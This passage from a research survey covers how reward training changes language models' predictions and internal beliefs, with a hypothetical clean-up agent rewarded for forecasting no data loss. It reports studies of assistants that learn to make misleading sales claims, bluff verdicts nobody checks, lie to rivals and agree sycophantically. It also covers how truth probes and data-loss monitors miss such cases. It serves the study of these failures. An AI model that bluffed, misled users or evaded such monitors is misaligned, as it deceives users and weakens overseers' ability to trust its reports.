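Over many steps, the error can keep an agent from learning. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert picked the best machine 60% of the time. An imitator that took its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three twenty-round runs. In three more runs, an imitator that treated its choices as interventions found the best machine each time. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the reason for the difference is exact. The first imitator counted each of its own choices as further evidence that an expert had preferred that machine.

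In text, a model can treat its own earlier words as it would an expert's choice. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who wrote it, so once the name is in its context, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

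Douglas and colleagues also tested a way to correct a network's predictions. A small network learned from experts opening a padlock with fifteen switches, where ten settings never changed and five varied from game to game. The experts knew the whole code, so in the records the padlock opened as soon as they had set the last switches. When the network played, its predictions of success diverged from the truth by 1.39 on a KL measure. The researchers then trained it on its own games, labelled with whether the padlock had really opened, and the divergence fell to 0.18. Its rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training mainly improved its predictions. The correction came from learning to predict real results. Reinforcement learning with masked observations also has the agent act and see real results, but its loss does not include predicting them.

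The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose requires a network to distinguish text it wrote from text it received. Trained chat models carry some information about this difference. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five chat models answers to the same questions. Each model's next-token predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no difference. In OLMo-3 32B, the gap appeared with supervised fine-tuning, at first only in the assistant's turn, and reinforcement learning later widened it. These results don't settle whether the models treat their own words as choices or as evidence, because a deluded model would also become more certain after reading its own guesses.

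### Counting on luck

Some agents are predictors that receive the desired result as part of their input. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recorded episodes labelled with their total reward. To use it, a developer enters a high reward, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows why this fails when results are partly random.

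Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, a gamble gives 1 or −6 with equal probability, and the recorded episodes contain each action equally often. Among the episodes that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third gambled and won. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17, whereas always taking the safe action would earn 1. More data would not change this, because the model already predicts correctly how often each action appears in episodes that earned 1. Conditioning on that reward implicitly predicts that the gamble always wins, as it did in every successful episode, when it actually wins half the time.

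Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a model conditioned on a goal reliably achieves it if and only if learning that an episode reached the goal would not change the predicted probabilities of what the environment does next. This is a condition on the world model, requiring that the goal carry no information about luck. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes so that the group label doesn't help a second network predict the environment, then conditions on each group's average reward instead of the individual result. On the gambling task, ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0, compared with −0.02 for ordinary conditioning. It also scored higher on Connect Four against a random opponent (0.99 compared with 0.80) and on the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 compared with 0.57). The problem largely disappears where actions have almost certain effects, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For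 Economics* (2026) lists near-determinism among the conditions under which such methods find the best policy.

Applying the anchored optimum to whole episodes, including their results, produces the same error. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes the formula in terms of trajectories. Suppose a clean-up destroys records 10% of the time and earns a reward of 1 only when it doesn't. With β = 0.5, weighting the outcomes by exp(r/β) cuts the probability of loss to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 7.39), or about 1.5%. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that this amounts to letting the agent control the environment as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. The agent would use that control to remove the rare disasters from risky actions. The solution is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and adjust only the actions.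 Ordinary reinforcement learning does this automatically for real outcomes, because the server determines them, but not for outcomes that the agent writes down in advance.

Conditioning on success can also make predictions too pessimistic. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe a mountain race with two trails. A forest trail leads to success with probability ¾ whatever the runner does later. A ridge trail leads to certain success if the runner takes the correct turn at a fork, and to a chasm otherwise. Runners in the data turn at random, so half of those on the ridge succeed. A model conditioned on success therefore chooses the forest over the ridge by three to two. Yet if it took the ridge, the same conditioning would make it turn correctly every time. Its prediction is accurate for the average runner but too pessimistic about the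 model's own chances. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining the model on its own actions reduces this mismatch.

The race is an awkward case for insulation because what an action leads to often depends on what the agent will do afterwards, and reinforcement learning changes that. A forecast frozen before training would still give the ridge even odds after the agent had learned the way. Predictions of this kind have to change with the policy to stay accurate, unlike predictions about whether a given command will delete a given file.

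### Optimism on purpose

Some developers want the reward to distort the world model. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, start from agents with a separate dynamics model, such as DreamerV3, and add a term to that model's loss:

−α Σ A log p(s′ | s, a)

where s′ is the simulated next state and A is its advantage. (A second small term keeps the predictions from becoming too certain.) It is the usual loss for a policy with the model's transition probability in place of the action's probability, so simulated transitions that lead to high reward become more probable. A programmer who forgot to mask the observation tokens would be adding much the same term by accident.

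A slight bias towards optimism in an agent's model encourages exploration. An agent that always does what its model recommends collects data only about the actions it takes. If the model underestimates the reward from another action, the agent never tries it, and the error remains. The bias leads the agent to try the action, and the real result then corrects the model. The idea goes back to Kumar and Becker, who proved in 1982 that the model still converges to the truth if the bias shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of observations.

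On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with limited experience, the optimistic version of DreamerV3 averaged 152.68% of the human score, against 97.45% for the original. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all of that difference. The optimistic version had the higher mean score in 14 games and the lower in 11. The benefit was clearer in tasks with rare rewards, such as swinging up a pole when the agent is rewarded only while the pole is upright. Mete and colleagues used a constant α of 0.0001, and performance on the pole task was poor at 0.1.

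Optimism is useful here because the rest of the loss keeps fitting the model to real transitions, and because a failed experiment only loses a game. The clean-up agent's masked loss, by contrast, has no term that trains it to predict the server's replies, and on a live server the agent would discover that its forecast was too optimistic only by destroying the records.

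## Experiments in small worlds where the correct belief is known

In a small artificial world that generates text by known rules, researchers can calculate what a model ought to believe after reading the text, and so measure exactly how far training for reward has moved its beliefs. This calculation isn't possible for the clean-up agent's beliefs about a company's disk after it reads the logs. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict text from such a world, rewarded them for choices that depend on only part of what the text reveals, and measured what happened to the rest of their knowledge.

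### Belief states

The worlds are *hidden Markov models*. Such a model is always in one of a few hidden states, moves between them at random with fixed probabilities, and emits a token at each step with probabilities that depend on its state. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*, and Bayes' rule gives its update after a token x:

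η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Here η is the old list, and T(x) is a table. For each pair of states, the table gives the chance of emitting x while moving from the first to the second.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each position a probability of 1/3. The first digit is then the fixed 1 with probability 1/3, and a 1 from the random position with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first case is twice as likely as the second, so an observer who sees a 1 should expect the random digit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

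Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. After "0, 1" the random digit must come next. After "1, 0" the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has an even chance of being 0 or 1 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a three-in-four chance of being 1 in the second. A good predictor has to keep track of such differences even though they don't yet affect its output.

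Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on processes like this and used linear regression to read the belief state from the activations. In one process the correct beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression recovered the fractal. In another, many belief states share the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations there closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-token predictions much less (0.31). *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, smaller for tokens further back, and a later layer turns the sum into something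 close to the full Bayesian belief.

Ordinary language models do this too, for processes that appear only in their prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models streams of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. A probe on the best layer predicted the correct belief with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the next-letter probabilities moved to match it. They caution that this also changes the part of the belief that determines the next-letter probabilities, which could explain the effect.

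### What the reward leaves out

In the main world that Li and colleagues built, each hidden state consists of a task variable and a nuisance variable, with three possible values each. The values of the task variable are called classes. Each of the six tokens combines a noisy sign of the class with a noisy sign of the nuisance variable. Occasionally a query prompts the network to choose a token, and the network earns a reward of 1 if that token belongs to the current class. Each class has two tokens, which always earn the same reward.

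A smaller version for the clean-up agent shows what such a reward ignores. Suppose a folder is either unlocked or locked, and either holds customer records or does not. The agent earns a reward for judging the lock correctly. Write its belief as four probabilities, in the order unlocked with records, unlocked without, locked with, locked without. The beliefs

b = (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and b′ = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)

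both give the folder an 80% chance of being unlocked, so every action has the same expected reward under both. Yet the probability that the folder holds records is 20% under b and 80% under b′.

In general, the expected rewards under a belief b are Mb for some matrix M, and two beliefs are equivalent for the reward when their difference d satisfies Md = 0. Li and colleagues call the set of these differences the *reward-null kernel*. They can compute it before training any network, so they already know exactly which information is irrelevant to the reward.

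In the main world, the kernel has six dimensions. Three are *next-token-visible*, meaning that a change along them alters the prediction of the next token. The other three are *next-token-invisible* and affect only the predictions of later tokens. For example, suppose one nuisance state usually emits the first of two symbols, another usually emits the second, and a third emits either at random. A belief split evenly between the first two states gives the same next-symbol prediction as certainty about the third, but the predictions differ once another symbol arrives.

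### Three fates and how to tell them apart

Suppose the clean-up agent stores its evidence that a folder is unlocked as a number x and its evidence that the folder holds records as a number y, and its tendency to run the command is x − y. Training for a reward that ignores the records could change this in three ways:

- *Erased*: y becomes zero for every folder.
- *Rerouted*: y stays as it was, but the tendency to run the command becomes x.
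- *Rescaled*: the agent stores y/10 and multiplies it by ten when it decides, so its behaviour is unchanged while the stored number has a hundredth of its former variance.

Erasure is a failure of insulation of content, and rerouting a failure of insulation of use. Rescaling is neither.

Li and colleagues separate the three with three measurements, each relative to the network before training for reward. The first is how well a linear probe can still decode the information. The second is how strongly the decision depends on it. They measure this without a probe, by feeding the network "twin" streams with the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols and comparing its choices. The correct class probabilities are identical for both twins, so any difference in the choices comes from the nuisance information. The third is the share of the activations' variance that the information accounts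 for.

The third measurement cannot replace the other two. Li and colleagues prove that multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and undoing it in the next step can change the variances almost arbitrarily, without changing what the network computes or what an unpenalised linear probe can decode. Studies of ordinary models usually lack a known kernel. *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, for instance, finds that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour while reward optimisation mostly reweights it. Li and colleagues object that such measurements cannot show whether information was lost, rerouted or rescaled.

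### Training with and without an anchor

The networks were four-layer transformers and two-layer GRUs, which are recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry a summary forward. After pretraining, all predicted almost as well as exact Bayesian calculation. Li and colleagues then trained every weight for 5,000 steps with one of several methods. These included supervised fine-tuning, which copies the labels of a demonstrator who knows the class; DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers; REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method; GRPO; and reinforcement learning with the exact gradient instead of samples. In the table, β is the weight of the KL anchor, and a network not yet trained for reward scores 1 in every column.

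| Training of the transformer | Visible part decodable | Invisible part decodable | Use in the decision | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Exact gradient, GRPO and DPO, β = 0.04 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| GRPO and REINFORCE, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
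| Supervised fine-tuning, long, with weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Exact gradient, β = 0.04, long, with weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

After supervised fine-tuning with one kind of label, the visible part was still 0.98 times as decodable as before, but the decision's use of it fell to 0.15. The demonstrator chose between two equally correct tokens without regard to the nuisance variable, and the network learned to do the same. The same network's next-token prediction, read at the same position, still responded to a swap of twins at 0.56 of its original strength. An agent in this condition could predict a server reply that reflects the customer records, yet choose its command with little regard to them. Its score would not show this, because supervised fine-tuning and anchored training at β = 1 produced practically the same reward, 0.693 and 0.691.

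With an anchor, the decision still depended on the information, as the formula for the anchored optimum predicts for equally rewarded outputs. Li and colleagues compared the trained policy's log-odds between the two tokens of a class with the reference model's, over many histories. A slope of 1 between the two sets of log-odds means the trained policy follows the reference exactly, and anchored training at β = 0.04 or more gave slopes between 0.93 and 1.02.

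Without an anchor, the slope fell to 0.43 under GRPO and 0.12 under the exact gradient. The small transformers settled on one token per class regardless of the history. Under GRPO, the policy favoured one token by about a hundred to one even where the reference gave the two tokens equal probability. Because all histories share the same weights, each update also shifted the choice after other histories, and this common shift became larger than the differences between histories before the reward levelled off. The exact gradient produced the same collapse, so sampling noise was not the cause. Under GRPO, the policy stopped collapsing somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02.

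The anchor's protection applies to choices between outputs with the same reward, but the clean-up agent has to choose between running the command, which earns more reward, and stopping. A variant of the experiment with a single token per class is closer to the agent's situation, because its actions usually differ in expected reward. In that variant, swapping twins moved 15% of the policy's probability at β = 1, 7% at β = 0.3 and 0.9% at β = 0.04, each within 0.1 percentage points of the theoretical prediction. At β = 0.04, a common setting, the reward can therefore leave the information with almost no effect on the decision that matters most for the rule.

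### What it takes to erase information

To find out when information disappears, Li and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps with strong *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight towards zero unless some part of the training objective counteracts it. Under supervised fine-tuning, the decodability of the invisible part fell to 0.69 of its original level after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000. The visible part kept 0.90 of its decodability. With the same weight decay, an anchored policy kept 0.64 for the invisible part, and 0.79 when they added a loss for predicting the next token.

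The GRUs lost more in some places and less in others, because everything a GRU does later depends on the one summary it carries. After supervised fine-tuning, the GRU's belief updates used the invisible part at about 0.01 of the original strength, although over half of it was still decodable. However, in a world where tracking the class requires knowing the nuisance variable, the GRU kept using the nuisance information under every training method. Knowledge of customer records would be similarly protected if later rewards depended on it, for instance because a missing file made the agent's next task fail.

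This is fairly good news for insulation of content, but only for information that the reward ignores. A forecast of "no data will be lost" is outside the kernel if making it earns the reward, and none of these experiments tested such a forecast.

### Kept but out of reach

Information that survives at low variance can still be hard to use. Li and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted a new linear readout to a task that needs the nuisance variable. On the original network, the readout reached 95% of the attainable reward in 154 to 244 steps. After anchored training it took 233 to 432 steps, and after unanchored training it took at least 943 and sometimes more than 2,000. After supervised fine-tuning it never reached that level within 2,000 steps. Once the variance had dropped two-hundredfold, a probe could still decode the nuisance information with an R² of 0.93, but the network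 was no more useful to the new readout than an untrained one. This is because a probe fitted by least squares can apply a large multiplier to a small signal, while a readout trained by small steps learns slowly from it.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had found earlier, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability, and that a little further training on a relevant task revives the suppressed ability. They retrained the network, whereas the readout in the newer test had to work with frozen activations. A data-loss alarm attached to a trained agent would also have to work with frozen activations.

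The developer would also need to fit the alarm's probe after training. At β = 0.04, the nuisance information rotated by 20 to 77 degrees within the activations during training. A probe fitted beforehand therefore failed on the trained network, although a newly fitted probe showed that the information was still intact.

### The same test in language models

Li and colleagues applied the probing method of Balcells and colleagues to three pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen family. Post-training changed the best R² for the belief state by at most 0.05. In the later layers, the activations occupied 12 to 19% fewer dimensions on a standard measure, but the invisible part's share of the variance rose.

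They then ran the reward experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. The prompt was a stream of six letters from the main world, a marker signaled that the next letter was due, and the GRPO reward depended only on that letter's class. Training changed small added matrices (LoRA adapters), so switching them off restored the reference model. With β at 0.3 or more, the slope returned to between 1.00 and 1.08 within 1,000 steps. At β = 0.04, it first overshot six- to ninefold. They continued one of these runs, and its slope came back only between steps 4,000 and 10,000. A short anchored run can therefore end far from the formula's optimum.

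Without an anchor, the language models departed from the reference in the opposite direction from the small transformers. They amplified its preferences ten to twenty times, and none collapsed onto one letter per class. At a slope of ten, a reference preference of 60 to 40 becomes about 98 to 2. The information stayed fully decodable, but the decision depended on it far too strongly. Changing the learning rate, training length or set of trainable weights did not remove the difference between the two kinds of network, and Li and colleagues do not determine its cause.

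### Longer tasks and more natural text

All these decisions took one step, and the chosen token never entered the stream, whereas a real agent's actions change what it sees next. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to predict the joint record of two simulated agents responding to each other. The networks kept their beliefs about each agent in separate parts of the activations (R² of at least 0.992), and replacing one belief changed the predictions accordingly. This is encouraging for monitoring beliefs about the server apart from beliefs about the agent, but the networks were trained only to predict, without any reward.

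The streams were also synthetic. The probes were linear, so information stored in a more complicated form would count as lost. Beliefs are harder to read from a model trained on natural-looking text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write text that depended on a hidden variable with eight values, then trained a small transformer on it. The best probe reached an R² of only 0.49 and identified the variable's current value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer.

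Experiments with longer tasks have so far mostly tested what reward teaches a network that starts with no knowledge. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks for reward in mazes and on simulated mountains. During training, the networks came to hold more information about variables that mattered for the reward and less about irrelevant ones. This loss did not require the extreme weight decay needed for erasure in the pretrained transformers. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, had agents steer small machines whose hidden state they could in principle work out from their observations. In a class of machines where no input ever merges two states, the trained agents failed to represent the state in 86 of 103 cases. Most of the agents that failed also earned little reward,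 and agents rarely earned high reward without knowing the state.

A network may learn more from reward if it already has the relevant knowledge. Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* that transformers with a more accurate internal representation of a Rubik's Cube generally gained more from GRPO. Every square of the cube matters for the solution, so the result does not cover knowledge that doesn't affect the reward.

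## What models say and what they represent after reinforcement learning

The clean-up agent earns reward by writing the forecast "no data will be lost," which makes that forecast different from the information that Li and colleagues tracked in their small worlds. Other researchers have rewarded language models for convenient claims and then tried to determine whether training changed what the models represent as true or only what they output. If only the output changed, a developer may still be able to recover the original prediction from the network, but that prediction may no longer exist if the representation changed too.

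### Claims that stop following the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested shopping assistants. A user wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. The assistant sees a table of product features. For the cheapest product, the researchers made the table show the feature as present, show it as absent, or leave it out, with 1,200 scenarios for each case. They then trained the assistant for immediate user satisfaction, and a second language model classified what the assistant told users. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

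| Feature in the assistant's table | Claims before training: present / unknown / absent | Claims after training: present / unknown / absent |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 / 8.8 / 3.7% | 97.8 / 1.0 / 1.2% |
| Not listed | 20.9 / 62.3 / 16.8% | 84.5 / 9.7 / 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8 / 26.3 / 61.9% | 67.9 / 6.3 / 25.8% |

Liang and colleagues summarise each half of the table with Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories go together:

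V = √( χ² / (N(k − 1)) )

Here N is the number of cases and k is the smaller of the number of rows and columns, which is 3. χ² is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over all nine cells, where "expected" is the number of cases a cell would hold if claims were independent of the facts. V is 0 if the claims are independent of the facts and 1 if the facts determine them completely. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

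V would also fall if the assistant had lost track of the facts. To test for this, Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the feature and took the probability of the first answer token as the belief. These beliefs changed much less than the claims. The researchers' "Bullshit Index", 1 minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim, rose by 0.285. They conclude that the assistant mostly stopped reporting the truth and did not become confused about it.

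However, the multiple-choice test is fairly easy, because when the feature was absent, the model only had to read this in the prompt. The answer is also an output of the trained network, in a format that the training did not reward. The test shows that the model can still report the fact when asked directly, but it does not show which representation guided the sales pitch.

Some of the misleading claims were literally true. For example, the assistant might praise a fund's past returns but leave out its risks. Such statements became more common after training, and the estimated harm each did to the user's purchase nearly doubled. A clean-up agent could likewise truthfully write that a command "only removes files older than a year" without mentioning that those files are customer records.

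### Rewarding a verdict that nobody can check

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward teaches a model to make claims it cannot support. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. A test can confirm the answer "buggy" if the model gives an input on which the program fails, but no test can confirm that a program is correct. A model rewarded for answering "correct" therefore also gets the reward on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov call this false answer a bluff.

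Let a bluff earn b and a confirmed bug report earn r, and let p be the probability that the model's report passes the check. An honest attempt then earns pr on average, so GRPO should favour honesty when

pr/b > 1

Suppose the clean-up agent gets a reward of 0.5 for saying "no data will be lost", which nobody checks, and 1 for naming a customer file that the command would delete. When it looks for such a file in a dangerous folder, it finds one 40% of the time, so an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average. In a group of eight attempts with three bluffs, the expected average reward is about 0.44, which gives each bluff an expected advantage of +0.06 and each honest attempt −0.04. Training therefore favours the bluff, even though the agent could often have found a file. If it found one 60% of the time, training would favour honesty.

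Most experiments used logic puzzles, in which a three-billion-parameter Qwen model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, and a reward of r for answering "underivable" with a valid proof. They measured honesty as the share of underivable puzzles that the model called underivable, and counted a run as collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. They also tested two code models and a reward for saying "I don't know" on school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed in any of the seven conditions.

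When the ratio is below 1, the outcome depends on whether the model's honest attempts improve before they disappear. For one model with an initial p of 0.77, both runs that started at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed. All four that started at 0.95 recovered and ended 68 to 85% honest, because p had risen to about 0.87 and raised the ratio above 1. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the nine runs with the check stayed honest, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

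Runs just above the threshold often became less honest at first. Rewarding "derivable" on derivable puzzles, where it is the right answer, also made it more probable on underivable ones. The inner product of gradients explains this effect. In one model, an update on derivable puzzles changed the verdict on underivable ones about as much as an update on other underivable puzzles did. The effect also occurs in the opposite direction. At a ratio of 3, the two code models eventually called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. A developer who rewards the clean-up agent too heavily for warnings may therefore get warnings about harmless commands too.

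### Ranking and cutoff

Bottman and Oblomkov then tested whether the collapsed models still represented which puzzles were derivable. Before reinforcement learning, they had fitted a linear probe to distinguish derivable from underivable puzzles, with scores above zero meaning "derivable". They applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten collapsed models. Its AUROC, the chance that a random derivable puzzle scores higher than a random underivable one, was between 0.92 and 0.99, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet at the original cutoff of zero, the probe classified 55 to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable.

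Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose underivable puzzles score around −2 and derivable ones around +2 before training, and around +1 and +3 afterwards. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still high, but every puzzle now scores above zero.

A high AUROC is therefore only limited evidence that content is insulated. For instance, the uniform shift towards "no loss" under a KL anchor would leave the AUROC unchanged because it preserves the ranking. The ranking is enough for a developer who wants the agent to choose the safest of several commands, but a rule that forbids the command above a 5% risk of loss also requires the predicted probability to be accurate.

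The cutoff result doesn't prove that the model's belief shifted, either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many probes output a distance from a boundary, not a calibrated probability. The scores may have moved for a reason unrelated to the model's confidence that a puzzle is derivable.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many of the cases a monitor needs to catch. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth probe to Qwen3-32B, froze the probe, and tested it on fifteen adapted versions of the model. Its median AUROC was 0.96, but with the cutoff set to allow 1% false positives, it detected only half of the positive cases. A data-loss alarm that performed like this would miss half of the dangerous commands.

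### Truth or the expected answer

The scores may also have changed because the probe partly tracks the answer the model is about to give. Before reinforcement learning, the model was almost fully honest, so its answer matched the truth on nearly every puzzle used to fit the probe.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tests this ambiguity with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. Training rewards the model for telling an ally the bit and for telling a rival the opposite value. After training, a Gemma-2-9B model lied to rivals on every test trial. On ally trials, the true bit and the rewarded answer are identical, so a probe fitted to those trials could be tracking either. On rival trials they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the answer will rank those trials in exactly the wrong order, even if the network still represents the true bit.

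The probe fitted to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, but a probe fitted to both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The low score is therefore weak evidence that training had removed or inverted the model's knowledge. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have been reading a copy of the prompt, which stated the bit. Jayabahu also found no sign that the model's answers depended on the recovered direction. Pushing the activations along that direction made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful.

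The collapsed puzzle-solvers nearly always answered "derivable", so a probe that read only the final verdict would give every puzzle about the same score. The probe's ranking of the puzzles stayed intact, which means that some information about the truth survived, if only as a slightly stronger leaning towards "underivable" on the puzzles that were in fact underivable. The scores also rose, as expected if the probe partly tracks the verdict. The evidence fits a model that kept its knowledge and changed its answers, but it doesn't rule out a change in belief.

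Refitting the probe after training can itself create differences. Jayabahu gave one model, with fixed weights, fourteen different instructions. Probes refitted for each instruction had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Frozen probes can also fail. When the model had to infer the bit from a comparison of two numbers, probes fitted on the original game and then frozen had AUROCs as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000. A developer comparing the clean-up agent before and after training should therefore use both kinds of probe, and fit them on some episodes in which the agent's forecast was false.

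### Truth directions before and after post-training

In ordinary released models, the representation of simple facts seems to change little. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their chat versions. The researchers gave a model a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France", replaced one of its activations with the matching one from "The city of Paris is in France", and measured how far the answer moved from "false" to "true". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the model stores the knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of the base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

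Activations from the base model almost always worked when the researchers inserted them into the chat model. Activations from the chat model often failed in the base model, so post-training seems to have kept the old representations and added new ones. Truth probes also transferred: a probe from the base model correctly classified 95.9% of statements about cities when applied to the chat model, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own probe. The direction that controls refusals did change. Removing the chat model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, whereas removing the base model's direction from the chat model left them at 95%.

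These results provide little evidence about how a model represents a fact it is rewarded for misreporting, since chat training doesn't reward lying about where Seattle is. Du and colleagues also read the activations just before the models answered "true" or "false", so their truth direction may partly represent the answer the model is about to give.

Reinforcement learning can rotate the direction that encodes information in a language model without destroying that information, as it did in the small worlds of Li and colleagues. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examined how models represent the difference between reasoning and factual recall. After GRPO, a new probe could still detect this difference, but the direction had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the original, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees.

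Sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, gives another comparison between behaviour and representation. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two releases of Llama 70B that share base weights but had different post-training. The rate of sycophantic answers fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the overlap between the network components involved in sycophancy and those involved in lying barely changed, from 57 of 72 to 51 of 72. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) warns against reading too much into how often a model changes its answer. Across 13 base and post-trained models, post-training mainly changed how firmly a model held its answer, and had much less effect on how far a user's claim moved it.

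### Training that shifts more than the answers

Some training does move the truth representation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. In the role of Darwin, for example, the model will say that light travels through an invisible aether. They used a probe to score the model's activations on false statements the figure would have accepted, with 0 set to the average score of false statements and 1 to that of true ones. They also wrote such claims into the model's replies, then challenged them with "Are you sure?" or asked questions whose answers depended on them.

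| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training with preference pairs and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is a broad turn towards harmful behaviour after training on narrow data, in this case bad medical advice. The figures in its row come from other false statements, and probe scores rose most for statements that deny or praise historical atrocities. None of the medical data concerned atrocities, so the shift went well beyond the training examples. Role-playing had little effect on the probe scores, even though the fine-tuned model stayed in character in 98% of identity tests.

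None of these methods is reinforcement learning, so the study shows that post-training can change a model's apparent beliefs, but not that rewarding convenient forecasts would change them. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), reward did make answers worse. GRPO rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers, and performance rose at first and then collapsed. The majority answer had been getting less accurate before the collapse, so each round of training reinforced more mistakes. Masking the incorrect majority answers stabilised performance. The model became less accurate in what it would say on reflection, but the researchers did not check whether its activations still represented the correct answers.

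*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to instil beliefs with a reward that penalised any mention of the tag marking a false fact, even in the model's reasoning. According to its limitations section, a model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before.

### Do truth probes measure belief?

All the evidence from probes faces the objection that they may track how plausible or familiar a statement sounds. Statements that the aether exists, for example, may sound familiar to a model because a great deal of old text treats it as real. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) answers part of the objection. In capable models, probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of those statements and on question answering, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein had found that probes failed on negated sentences.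 But the paper accepts that such probes probably detect a mixture of truth and widely held human belief, because models learn from human text.

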